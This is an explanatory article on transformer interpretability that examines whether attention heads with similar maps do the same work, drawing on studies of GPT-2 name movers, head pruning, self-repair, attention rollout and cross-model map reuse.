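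These experiments show that the search for relevant tokens is partly redundant. They don't show whether the layers use those tokens in the same way, and layers can select identical tokens without having similar heads. Suppose layer 7 has one head that divides its weight equally between "The" and "dog" and another that divides it equally between "barks" and "loudly". In layer 8, one head attends equally to "The" and "barks", and the other to "dog" and "loudly". Both layers select the same four tokens, but no head in one has a similarity above 0.5 with any head in the other.

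## Do layers with similar maps do the same work?

Two heads can have identical attention maps and still add entirely different information to the residual stream. GPT-2 small contains heads that attend to the same names as other heads but shift the prediction in the opposite direction. So similar maps don't show that two layers do the same work. One published argument that layers with similar maps do distinct work relies on comparing their queries, keys and values, but these can differ completely between two heads that compute the same thing.

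### One map, two kinds of information

In some of their models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that copy a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. Many other heads copy the word itself. If a model had one head of each kind with the same attention map, the two heads would still copy different information from the words they attend to.

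The input is "The dogs often", and the model has to predict a verb. Three numbers in each token's residual stream matter here. The first is 1 for a dog, the second is 1 for a cat, and the third is 1 for a plural noun and −1 for a singular one. These numbers are (1, 0, 1) for "dogs" and (0, 0, 0) for the other two tokens. Both heads give "often" the attention row (0.1, 0.9, 0), so their total variation similarity is 1.

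Head A's value-output part keeps the first two numbers and sets the third to zero. Head B's keeps only the third. If both heads always look for the subject, their maps stay the same when the noun changes, but their outputs do not:

| Input | Head A adds | Head B adds |
|---|---|---|
| The dogs often | (0.9, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.9) |
| The dog often | (0.9, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −0.9) |
| The cats often | (0, 0.9, 0) | (0, 0, 0.9) |

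The cosine similarity of the two outputs is 0 for every input. Without head A, the model could choose a plural verb but not one that suits dogs. Without head B, it could not choose between "bark" and "barks".

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a real case in GPT-2 small. In the test sentences, one of two named people gives something to the other, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Three heads in the tenth and eleventh of the model's 12 layers, called name movers, attend from the last token to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59 and raise that name's score. Two negative name movers, in the eleventh and twelfth layers, lower the scores of the names they attend to.

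Wang and colleagues tested what each head copies, regardless of where it attends, by passing the residual streams of names straight through its value-output part. For the name movers, the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers, the figure was 98% after the sign of the output was reversed. The paper describes the two kinds of head as otherwise alike, but gives no similarity score for their maps. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* separated the same five heads using only their weights, classifying three as copying names and two as suppressing them. It also found that each of the five performs many other mappings between words, so one task shows only part of what a head does.

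Heads that share a simple attention pattern may still do different work. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compared heads in one layer that help attend to the previous token. The heads seemed to write largely to different parts of the residual stream, although the effects were weak.

### Why a cosine near zero proves little

Mu and colleagues concluded that adjacent layers serve distinct functions despite their similar maps, because the cosine similarity between the layers' queries, keys and values is near zero. The conclusion may be right, but these cosines are poor evidence for it, because the vectors inside a head have no fixed orientation.

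Take the query (3, 1) and the key (1, 2), whose dot product is 5. Turning both by 90 degrees gives (−1, 3) and (−2, 1), whose dot product is also 5. Yet the new query has a cosine of 0 with the old one, and so does the new key. If a head's weights turned all its queries and keys in this way, its map would stay the same on every input. In general, for any rotation matrix R,

(QR)(KR)ᵀ = QRRᵀKᵀ = QKᵀ

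because RRᵀ is the identity matrix. The same applies to values if the output projection undoes the rotation:

A(VR)(RᵀW_O) = AVW_O

*GaugeQuant* (2026) applies these rotations to the values to make models easier to store at low precision. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) found that merging separately trained models works better if the method for matching their weights accounts for rotations.

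The objection also holds for Llama 3 8B, one of the models in the comparison, although its rotary position embedding restricts the rotations. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) sets out exactly which changes to the queries and keys leave a head's logits unchanged. Without rotary embedding, any invertible matrix can transform the keys if the queries receive the matching inverse. With it, the numbers in a query or key form pairs, and each pair can only rotate and change scale. Rotating all 64 pairs in a Llama 3 8B head by 90 degrees is still allowed, and it gives every query and key a cosine of exactly 0 with the original.

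A cosine near zero is also the expected default. Two unrelated directions in 128 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.09 of zero, and training doesn't obviously align the queries of different layers. If the comparison paired heads by index, as seems likely, even two layers with the same heads in a different order would score near zero.

A valid comparison of weights uses the products W_QW_Kᵀ and W_VW_O, in which the rotations cancel. With rotary embedding, the first product needs the positional rotation between its two factors and has to be compared at several distances between tokens. For two such products M and N, a suitable score is

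cos(M, N) = Σᵢⱼ MᵢⱼNᵢⱼ / (‖M‖ ‖N‖)

where ‖·‖ is again the square root of the sum of squared entries. For heads A and B above, the value-output products have no non-zero cell in common, so the score is 0. A head and a rotated copy of itself score 1.

A head's query-key product carries information about what the head does. Bento measured how much this product varies with distance, relative to its size without positional rotation. The variation was low in induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that came after it. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between this measure and induction behaviour ranged from −0.55 to −0.74.

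The products have two weaknesses. Adding the same number to every logit in a row doesn't change the map but can change the query-key product, as Bento notes. The products also give weight to directions that real residual streams may rarely use. Comparing the vectors that two heads add to the residual stream on the same text avoids both problems, and rotations don't affect it either. *HydraHead* converted such vectors in Qwen3 1.7B directly into next-token predictions and found that the 16 heads of a layer in the later half of the model favoured many different tokens. That result is for heads within one layer, but the method works equally well between layers.

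### Heads that agree only on average

Two heads can have the same average map and still respond differently to each text, as an earlier example showed, and this has happened in at least one trained model. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no feed-forward networks. Each input consisted of two handwritten characters with their labels, then a third character for the model to label. By the end of training, all eight heads in the second layer gave the correct label an average weight of about 0.8. Their average maps looked identical, but two heads could behave quite differently on individual inputs.

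Singh and colleagues also sharpened the attention of one head at a time. The sharpened head performed better when it was the only active head in its layer, but the model often performed worse when all eight were active. The heads therefore seem to depend on each other's errors and strengths instead of each doing the whole task alone. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and all the heads were in one layer of a very small model.

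The same model shows that one set of weights can also take part in different computations. Early in training, the model labelled the third character by matching it to one of the first two. Later it relied on labels it had memorised and used the context only to narrow the choice. When Singh and colleagues put the second layer's final weights into earlier versions of the model, all but the very earliest still behaved largely as before. The strategy changed because heads in the first layer switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. Two heads in different layers could therefore have identical weights and still do different work, because their inputs differ.

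*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) found that a head's typical map and its function can appear at different times in training. At an early checkpoint of a Pythia model, a group of heads already attended to the previous token, but tests of their effect on the model did not show the corresponding function. In an OLMo model, first-token heads did useful work before their usual pattern formed.

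### Moving trained heads to other layers

If neighbouring layers do similar work, a trained head might still be useful one layer earlier or later. Druzhinin tested this on 200 heads in 40 layers of SegFormer-B5, the image-segmentation model whose heads could fit into half as many layers without measurable loss. Druzhinin compared removing each head with moving it to an adjacent layer, leaving all weights unchanged. There were 390 possible moves. Accuracy is the average overlap between the regions the model marks and the true regions, and was about 0.96 for the full model.

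| Accuracy lost by removing the head | Moves tested | Moving was better than removing |
|---|---|---|
| Any amount | 390 | 181 (46%) |
| At least 0.00002 | 108 | 68 (63%) |
| At least 0.00005 | 42 | 38 (90%) |
| At least 0.0001 | 22 | 20 (91%) |
| At least 0.0002 | 6 | 6 (100%) |

The heads whose removal lowered the score most were usually still useful when moved to a neighbouring layer. Part of this trend may be statistical, because the loss from removing a head and the benefit of moving it are both measured against the score of the model without that head. If that score happens to be low on the images tested, the head looks important and moving it looks helpful. In a further control, a trained head did not always do better than a newly initialised one.

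If removing a head does not hurt the model's performance, other heads may already do its work. If removing it hurts performance but moving it to a neighbouring layer does not, the head is not redundant, because the model needs its work and nothing in the neighbouring layer was already doing it fully.

Druzhinin then moved 24 heads and retrained different parts of the model. Without retraining, accuracy fell by an average of 0.000025. It fell by 0.000067 when only the moved head was retrained, but rose by 0.000141 when the feed-forward network just before the head was retrained too. Some of that gain probably comes from the extra training alone. In the larger experiment with 120 heads, similar training raised accuracy from 0.9595 to 0.9604 even with every head in its original place.

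A head's input mattered far more. When the 120 heads were gathered into 10 layers, using the new layers' preprocessing lowered accuracy by 0.0227, while sharing only the first normalisation step lowered it by 0.0019. Most of the loss came from the step that shrinks the grid of image patches, a step language models don't have. Even with the original preprocessing, there was a limit to how few layers the heads could be gathered into. Accuracy was 0.0003 lower with 14 layers and 0.0013 lower with 10 than in similarly trained models that kept the heads in place.

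### Head pruning

Researchers remove attention heads to find out which ones a model needs. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace this approach to two groups working in 2019. Michel and colleagues zeroed the output of each of BERT's 144 heads in turn and found that most contributed little. Voita and colleagues gave every head a learned on-off switch and trained the model to rely on fewer heads. Both studies suggested that a model could lose most of its heads without a catastrophic drop in performance.

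These findings were about whether heads are dispensable. A head can be dispensable because another head does the same work or because its work doesn't matter for the test. Kadem and Zheng also point out that when two heads do the same necessary work, testing them one at a time makes both look unimportant. Removing either one has little effect, but removing both does serious damage.

A head's measured importance also depends on which heads are already gone. Before moving any heads, Druzhinin removed them from SegFormer one by one without retraining:

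| Heads left | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.9600 |
| 150 | 0.9608 |
| 120 | 0.9595 |
| 100 | 0.9599 |
| 80 | 0.9584 |

Accuracy rose, fell, rose again and fell again as heads were removed, so no particular number of removed heads marks the point where redundancy ends. Removing the heads in a different order might have given a different curve.

Testing every combination would avoid the problem but is rarely possible. The circuit that Wang and colleagues identified in GPT-2 has 26 heads, which form about 67 million subsets. They tested some subsets by removing the same heads from the circuit alone and from the full model. Removing random subsets or whole groups of similar heads gave similar results in both, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But a search for the worst cases found subsets for which the two results differed by up to 3.09, against the full model's original score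 of 3.56, so other parts of the model could evidently do much of the circuit's work.

### When other heads compensate

In the clearest example, Wang and colleagues removed all three name-mover heads at once by replacing the heads' outputs with averages from sentences with unrelated names. The model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%. Other heads now supplied the name, and the team examined the eight with the largest effect.

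Before the removal, four of those eight heads closely resembled the name movers. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured "John", and one seemed to follow the subjects of clauses. A search for similar maps in the intact model could therefore have missed half the ones that later compensated.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one whole attention layer in a language model recalling facts, another compensated by increasing its effect. This surprised them, since a model never loses a layer in normal use.

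Rushing and Nanda (*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, 2024) tested individual attention heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text, then compared the drop in the correct token's score with the head's direct contribution to that score. If a head contributes 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. They found compensation in several model families, but it was generally incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution.

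Not all of it involves other heads. The model rescales the final residual stream before predicting a token, and removing a head often makes the stream shorter, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. If S and S′ are the lengths before and after, and D is the change in the head's direct contribution, then with nothing else responding,

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × D

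Suppose the original score is 15, D is −0.5, and the stream shrinks so that S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. This is less than half the expected loss of 0.5, even though no other head has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of the compensation they measured.

The rest may not come from spare copies either. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that later parts of the model are already opposing a signal before anyone removes it, and that removal merely ends the opposition. Their experiments asked four language models whether statements were true or false. Instead of deleting the one or two neurons that carried much of the answer, they varied the signal λ in those neurons from 1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (the value for the opposite answer). They found that a later unit's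 contribution to the answer approximately follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

A unit with own = 0.1 and γ = −0.3 contributes −0.2 in the intact model and 0.1 when the signal is neutral. In an ordinary removal experiment, a researcher would see its contribution rise by 0.3 and might describe the unit as a backup that switched on, but the unit follows the same rule in both cases.

Of 81 later units, which included feed-forward neurons and parts of attention heads, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the results at two others well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten name-task heads the test could reach followed the rule, all with negative slopes. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the effect in the true-or-false experiments, much less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments, perhaps because the tasks and interventions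 were so different. Ahmad and colleagues tested few tasks and chose units linked to words for truth and falsity, so the share of negative slopes may not be typical. But if they are right about the mechanism, a model can withstand the loss of a head even if no other head does the same work.

### What would show repeated computation

To find out whether a head in layer 8 repeats the work of one in layer 7, a researcher could start by comparing what the two heads add to the residual stream, one input at a time. If both copy a noun's grammatical number, changing "dogs" to "dog" should reverse both outputs, and changing "dogs" to "cats" should leave both unchanged. Head A in the worked example has the same map as head B, but its output would not reverse in the first case and would change in the second.

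Two similar outputs could still differ in an important detail, such as information that another head added to "dogs" after layer 7 had read it. To check for this, the researcher can hold the layer 8 head's map fixed and recompute its values from the streams that layer 7 received, keeping layer 8's normalisation. If the output hardly changes, the head uses almost none of the information added after layer 7 read the streams.

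The next test is to replace the layer 8 head's whole output with the layer 7 head's. If the two heads do the same work, the model's predictions should stay the same, but they should get worse when the replacement output comes from a different text. If they don't get worse, the first swap might have worked only because the layer 8 head's output didn't matter. Copying attention maps between layers might work for the same reason, since some models still work when attention layers are skipped.

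Finally, if two heads are duplicates, removing either should do little harm, while removing both should do much more harm than the two separate losses combined. Two heads that provide different clues to the same answer could also produce this result, so the researcher should repeat the single removals with every other head's output and the final rescaling held at their normal values. If the model still performs well, the remaining head's normal output is sufficient. If it fails only under these conditions, changes elsewhere in the model had been compensating for the missing head, and the two heads were not duplicates.

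## What can a researcher conclude about a model's internals from similar maps?

Similar maps show that two heads attend to the same positions in a text. A researcher can use this to sort heads into groups, trace which tokens influence an output, or compare two models. Each use relies on an assumption about what the heads do with the information they read from those positions, which the maps alone cannot confirm.

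### One description for many heads

Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads, too many to study one by one. If their maps fall into a few types, a researcher can describe each type instead of each head. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of how protein models detect repeated sequences, sorted heads of ESM-3 into three clusters. One cluster contains 99 heads, spread from the first layer to the last, and another contains seven.

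The method it used, k-means, always returns as many clusters as the researcher asks for, even if the heads don't form separate groups. The silhouette score tests for this. If a is a head's average distance to the other heads in its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, then

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette score is near 1 when groups are well separated and near 0 when they overlap. *Pruning as a Lens* (2026) clustered the heads of two Vision Transformers by how their peak attention from the classification token varied across images. Heads at different depths often behaved alike, but the average score stayed between 0.07 and 0.14 for every number of clusters from 2 to 10. A head that scores 0.10 is, on average, only 10% closer to the heads in its own group than to those in the nearest other group.

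The clusters also changed with the images. When the larger model's heads were divided into three clusters, one cluster contained only heads from the last three layers on one dataset, but heads from throughout the network on another. A description of that cluster would therefore depend on the dataset as well as the model.

Heads in a stable group can still differ. Heads with the same average map can respond differently to individual inputs, and a single map can contain several patterns. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) found square-like structures with strong diagonals that recur at different sizes in different heads, and suggests analysing maps as combinations of such motifs. A single group label can't show that two heads share one motif but differ in others.

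Grouping by layer has similar problems. According to *HydraHead*, each of the last nine layers of Qwen3 1.7B contains both heads that are critical for long contexts and heads that are replaceable. Groups are therefore useful for choosing which heads to examine, but a researcher should check whether a group's description holds for the heads that fit the group least well.

### One function spread over several heads

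Grouping also assumes that a head is the right unit to describe. In the small model Singh and colleagues trained, the second layer had to process 12,800 classes with eight heads of eight dimensions each. They suggested that the heads process the classes jointly, in superposition, rather than each processing a fixed set.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to language models. The paper proposes that a head can take part in several attention functions, or units, and that a unit can be spread over several heads. As evidence, it cites heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" but also help with acronyms, and an attempt to interpret every head in GPT-2, which failed for more than 90% of them.

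An invented example shows how a unit can be invisible in every map. Two heads have the rows (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), and both read the same number from each token. The first head adds its weighted average to the residual stream, and the second subtracts half of its own:

(0.6, 0.2, 0.2) − 0.5 × (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) = (0.5, 0, 0)

Together, the heads copy information from the first token alone, although neither map shows this.

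To find such units, He and colleagues replace each attention layer with a much larger set of narrow heads, a method they call Lorsa. Each narrow head reads one number from each token's stream and writes along one direction. For token i, its activation is

zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where A is its attention map and vⱼ is the number that it reads from token j. Only the heads with the largest activations write anything. Training adjusts the new layer until its output is as close as possible to the original's. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 narrow heads replace the 12 heads of each layer, with 64 active for each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 replace 32, with 128 active.

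They then calculated how much each original head contributes to each unit, and counted the fewest heads needed to account for more than 90% of it. The main text says that about 25% of units are spread over several heads. The appendix gives a higher figure for Pythia-160M:

| Original heads needed | Share of units |
|---|---|
| One | about 1/2 |
| Two | about 1/4 |
| Three | about 1/8 |
| More than three | about 1/8 |

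By this count, half of the units span two or more heads, and a quarter span three or more. These figures also depend on the 90% threshold, since a unit that gets 89% of its output from one head counts as spanning at least two.

One unit in Pythia-160M predicts "you" when the word has followed a similar context earlier in the text. Two heads in the sixth layer contribute almost equally to this unit, even though one head's overall effect on this kind of prediction is more than six times the other's. Removing just one of these heads would show only part of how the model predicts "you".

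The units also show how heads can read the same token for different purposes. When Llama 3.1 8B processes "36+62=", three units in one layer attend to "36". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions, so the units are not redundant even though they all fetch information from the same token.

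It is less certain how far the method reveals new attention patterns. In one test, the method left 11.3% of the variation in a layer's output unexplained. When He and colleagues fixed the query and key weights to those of the original heads, that figure rose only to 12.4%. Most of the decomposition may therefore come from splitting the heads' outputs rather than from finding new attention patterns.

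The method also decomposes one layer at a time. If heads in layers 7 and 8 each do half of one computation, the method will find a separate unit in each layer. Their similar maps would look like repetition, although both halves are necessary. He and colleagues suggest a version that covers several layers at once, but have not built one.

### Attention rollout

A late layer's map doesn't show which input tokens influenced an output, because by then every token's representation contains information from other tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, which combines the maps of all layers.

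Rollout first averages the heads in each layer. It then averages the resulting map A with the identity matrix I, to represent the part of each stream that bypasses attention:

Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

Suppose that a causal model with two layers has the same map in both:

| Row for | Map: The, dog, barks | After averaging with I |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| dog | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.3, 0.7, 0 |
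| barks | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 |

Information from "The" can reach "barks" along three paths. It can stay at "The" in layer 1 and move to "barks" in layer 2 (0.1 × 1), pass through "dog" (0.3 × 0.3), or move to "barks" in layer 1 and stay there (0.6 × 0.1). These add up to 0.25, and the same calculation for the other tokens gives the row (0.25, 0.39, 0.36). Adding up the paths is equivalent to multiplying the layers' matrices, here Â₂Â₁, as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains.

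When the map is repeated over 12 layers instead of two, rollout gives "The" 96% of the "barks" row, although each map gives it only 20%. Under a causal mask, weight can move only to earlier tokens, so it accumulates on the first one. Abnar and Zuidema studied a model with two-way attention and warned that rollout would favour early tokens in causal models. With two-way attention, repeating a map usually makes all the rows alike, so rollout stops distinguishing between tokens.

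Rollout also doesn't show whether a repeated map moves any more information between tokens. If the second layer's values were all close to zero, "barks" would still get 0.3 of its information from "dog", as it did after layer 1, but rollout would give 0.39.

Abnar and Zuidema tested the method on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They hid each word in turn, measured the effect on the prediction, and compared the words' importance with their attention weights:

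| Rank correlation with importance | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw map | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout up to this layer | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Rollout clearly improves on the raw maps of the later layers, which are almost uniform above layer 3. But the raw map of layer 1 does about as well as rollout through all six layers, so combining the layers adds little here. The result is the same when gradients measure importance, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.54.

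In a larger model trained to judge sentiment, the final correlation with gradients was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for the raw map. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) says that the evaluation didn't use benchmarks that identify the relevant words independently of the model.

### Separating short paths from long ones

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, found that rollout looks much the same for different texts, because attention sinks dominate it. They therefore separate the paths by how many times they pass through attention. For two layers, leaving out the factors of 0.5,

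(A₂ + I)(A₁ + I) = I + (A₁ + A₂) + A₂A₁

The middle term contains the paths with one attention step. Dividing it by the number of layers gives first-order attention, which is the average of the layers' maps. The last term gives second-order attention.

If every layer has the same map, first-order attention equals that map regardless of the number of layers, so it doesn't drift towards the first token. Full rollout gives hardly any weight to short paths like those in first-order attention. In a 28-layer model, only 3,683 of the 268 million possible paths, or about 0.0014%, have at most three attention steps.

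Liang and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise which of 1,000 sentences had produced a map. It learned from four models and was tested on a model from another family, where guessing would be right 0.1% of the time:

| Input to the classifier | Qwen2 1.5B | Electra-base |
|---|---|---|
| Full rollout | 27.9% | 13.6% |
| First-order attention | 52.6% | 95.2% |
| Second-order attention | 67.1% | 76.3% |
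| Third-order attention | 76.5% | 58.1% |

The low-order maps thus depend on the text in ways that different models share, and some of these ways are grammatical. A separate network given only BERT-base's first-order attention identified which word each word grammatically depends on 81% of the time, compared with 46% for rollout.

When the researchers gave the source models random weights or shuffled their layers, accuracy fell below 2%. An average doesn't depend on the order of its parts, so shuffling must have lowered accuracy by changing the maps themselves. Each layer was now receiving a stream that it had not been trained to process.

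First-order attention averages over all of a model's layers, so these results don't show that the layers of any one model are alike. Liang and colleagues also removed unusually large weights before the comparison, which takes out much of the weight on attention sinks. The similarity they found is therefore in the smaller weights.

### Running one model on another's maps

A stricter way to compare two models is to check whether one can use the other's attention maps. *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* does this for pairs of models with the same tokenizer. The smaller model computes its own maps in the first few layers. In every later layer, each head uses a weighted mixture of the heads' maps from one layer of the larger model. Layers are paired in order from the end, starting with the last layer of each model.

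As in comparisons within a model, the early layers were harder to match than the middle and late layers. No layer of the larger model fit the smaller model's early layers well. Computing 15 layers normally instead of three didn't improve the smaller model's answers in conversations.

Borrowing maps made the smaller model 15–20% faster at reading a prompt, with little loss of quality on fairly short texts. On texts of 20,000 tokens, scores fell by 6% to 25%:

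| Maps from → used by | Own maps | Borrowed maps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B → 1.7B | 0.305 | 0.288 |
| Qwen3 14B → 8B | 0.526 | 0.392 |
| Ministral3 8B → 3B | 0.454 | 0.348 |
| Ministral3 14B → 8B | 0.550 | 0.481 |

The main cause of the lower score may be compression rather than differences between the models' maps. To save memory, the system stores only the parts of each map with the most weight. In a separate test, compressing Ministral3 3B's own maps to the same degree lowered its score by 23%, about as much as using another model's compressed maps did.

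The experiment shows that one model's attention maps contain much of the information another model needs about which tokens to attend to. It is weaker evidence that the two models compute the same thing, because the smaller model still uses its own value vectors and the mixing weights were trained to improve its answers, not to reproduce its original maps. Giving the same layers uniform maps instead would show how much the other model's maps contribute.

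### The dispute over attention as explanation

All of these uses depend on how far attention weights explain what a model does. In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights do not explain a model's predictions. They studied text classifiers with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, an older design that reads one word at a time. The attention weights correlated poorly with other measures of a word's importance. When they shuffled the weights, or searched for very different ones, they often got nearly the same prediction.

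In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the first result but disputed the second. The search chose new weights separately for each text and ignored the part of the model that normally computes them, so it didn't show that any trained model would attend that way. They also argued that an explanation need not be the only possible one, since a classifier that reduces a 179-word review to a single number can reach that number in many ways.

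They also tested whether the classifiers needed learned attention weights by making the weights uniform. The score for sorting news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, while the score for identifying diabetes from hospital notes fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Changing the attention weights can reveal little about the news classifier, because it hardly uses them.

In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its context. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. The original weights therefore carried information about which words matter. Attention weights alone can still rank words poorly by importance. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text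 Classification* (2021) cites a test in which multiplying the weights by their gradients produced a better ranking.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) finds a similar limit in language models. It told a model not to use a certain word and compared the cases in which the model avoided the word with those in which it used it. Averaged over heads and layers, attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 1.2% when the model avoided the word and 1.1% when it used it. Attention to "Do not" was 0.6% in both cases. Individual heads may have differed, but the average map did not show which outcome would follow.

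Similarity between layers allows a new test in this dispute, which is to replace one layer's attention map with a neighbouring layer's. Jain and Wallace's alternative weights were artificial, but the model itself computed the neighbouring map for the same text, so the swap partly answers the objection that no trained model would attend that way. In the late layers of Llama 3 8B, such swaps barely affected performance on knowledge questions but damaged performance on mathematics. Whether a particular map is needed to explain an answer can therefore depend on the task.

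Similarity also limits how much weight a researcher should give to agreement between layers. If ten layers attend to "dog", they don't provide ten independent pieces of evidence that "dog" determined the answer, because their inputs are closely related. Wu and colleagues mentioned the dispute when they compared attention maps, but left its consequences for their similarity scores to later work.

### Testing a claim of redundancy

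Wu and colleagues described the higher-layer heads that closely match a first-layer head as a form of redundancy. They suggested that this redundancy could explain why researchers can prune many heads, a claim worth testing.

Suppose a 12-layer BERT is trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and eight of its upper layers each have such a head. The claim is that these eight heads could use first-layer maps without loss. The numbers that follow are invented.

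A researcher can compute the total variation similarity of each pair of maps for each sentence, then repeat the calculation without the special markers at the start and end of the text, which often act as attention sinks.

The researcher uses half of the sentences to match each upper head with the most similar of the 12 first-layer heads. Every other step keeps these matches fixed and uses the other half of the sentences, so that a chance match can't inflate the result.

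A researcher can get two baselines by repeating the matching with shuffled keys, and again with maps from different sentences of the same length. The shuffled-key baseline will probably be high, because BERT's first-layer heads attend broadly. If it were 0.70, a similarity of 0.80 would give a corrected score of only 0.33.

A researcher can intervene by replacing all eight maps at once with those of their partners, without retraining or changing the value-output parts. The first step is to check how much attention this moves. If the maps were 95% similar, the swap would move only 5% of the weight, and unchanged accuracy would mean little. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) confirms that 16–24% of the attention has moved before looking for a change in behaviour.

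Next, give the same heads uniform maps, and in a separate run remove their outputs. Repeat everything on models trained from several random starts, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did with eight, to find the normal variation. If normal accuracy is 84.0% and varies by 0.3 points, the possible results include these:

| Partner's maps | Uniform maps | Heads removed | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83.9% | 81.5% | 80.8% | First-layer maps can replace the originals |
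| 83.9% | 83.8% | 80.9% | The heads matter, but their maps hardly do |
| 83.9% | 83.9% | 83.8% | The heads are dispensable on this task |
| 81.6% | 81.4% | 80.8% | The claim is false |

Only the first result supports the claim that the upper heads need a map like layer 1's and could reuse that one. In the second and third results, the swap succeeds for reasons unrelated to the similarity of the maps.

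To test whether this similarity explains why pruning works, researchers still need to compare removing upper heads that have a close first-layer match with removing other heads from the same layers. Removing the matched heads should do less damage if the explanation is right, and if the damage is the same, the explanation is wrong.
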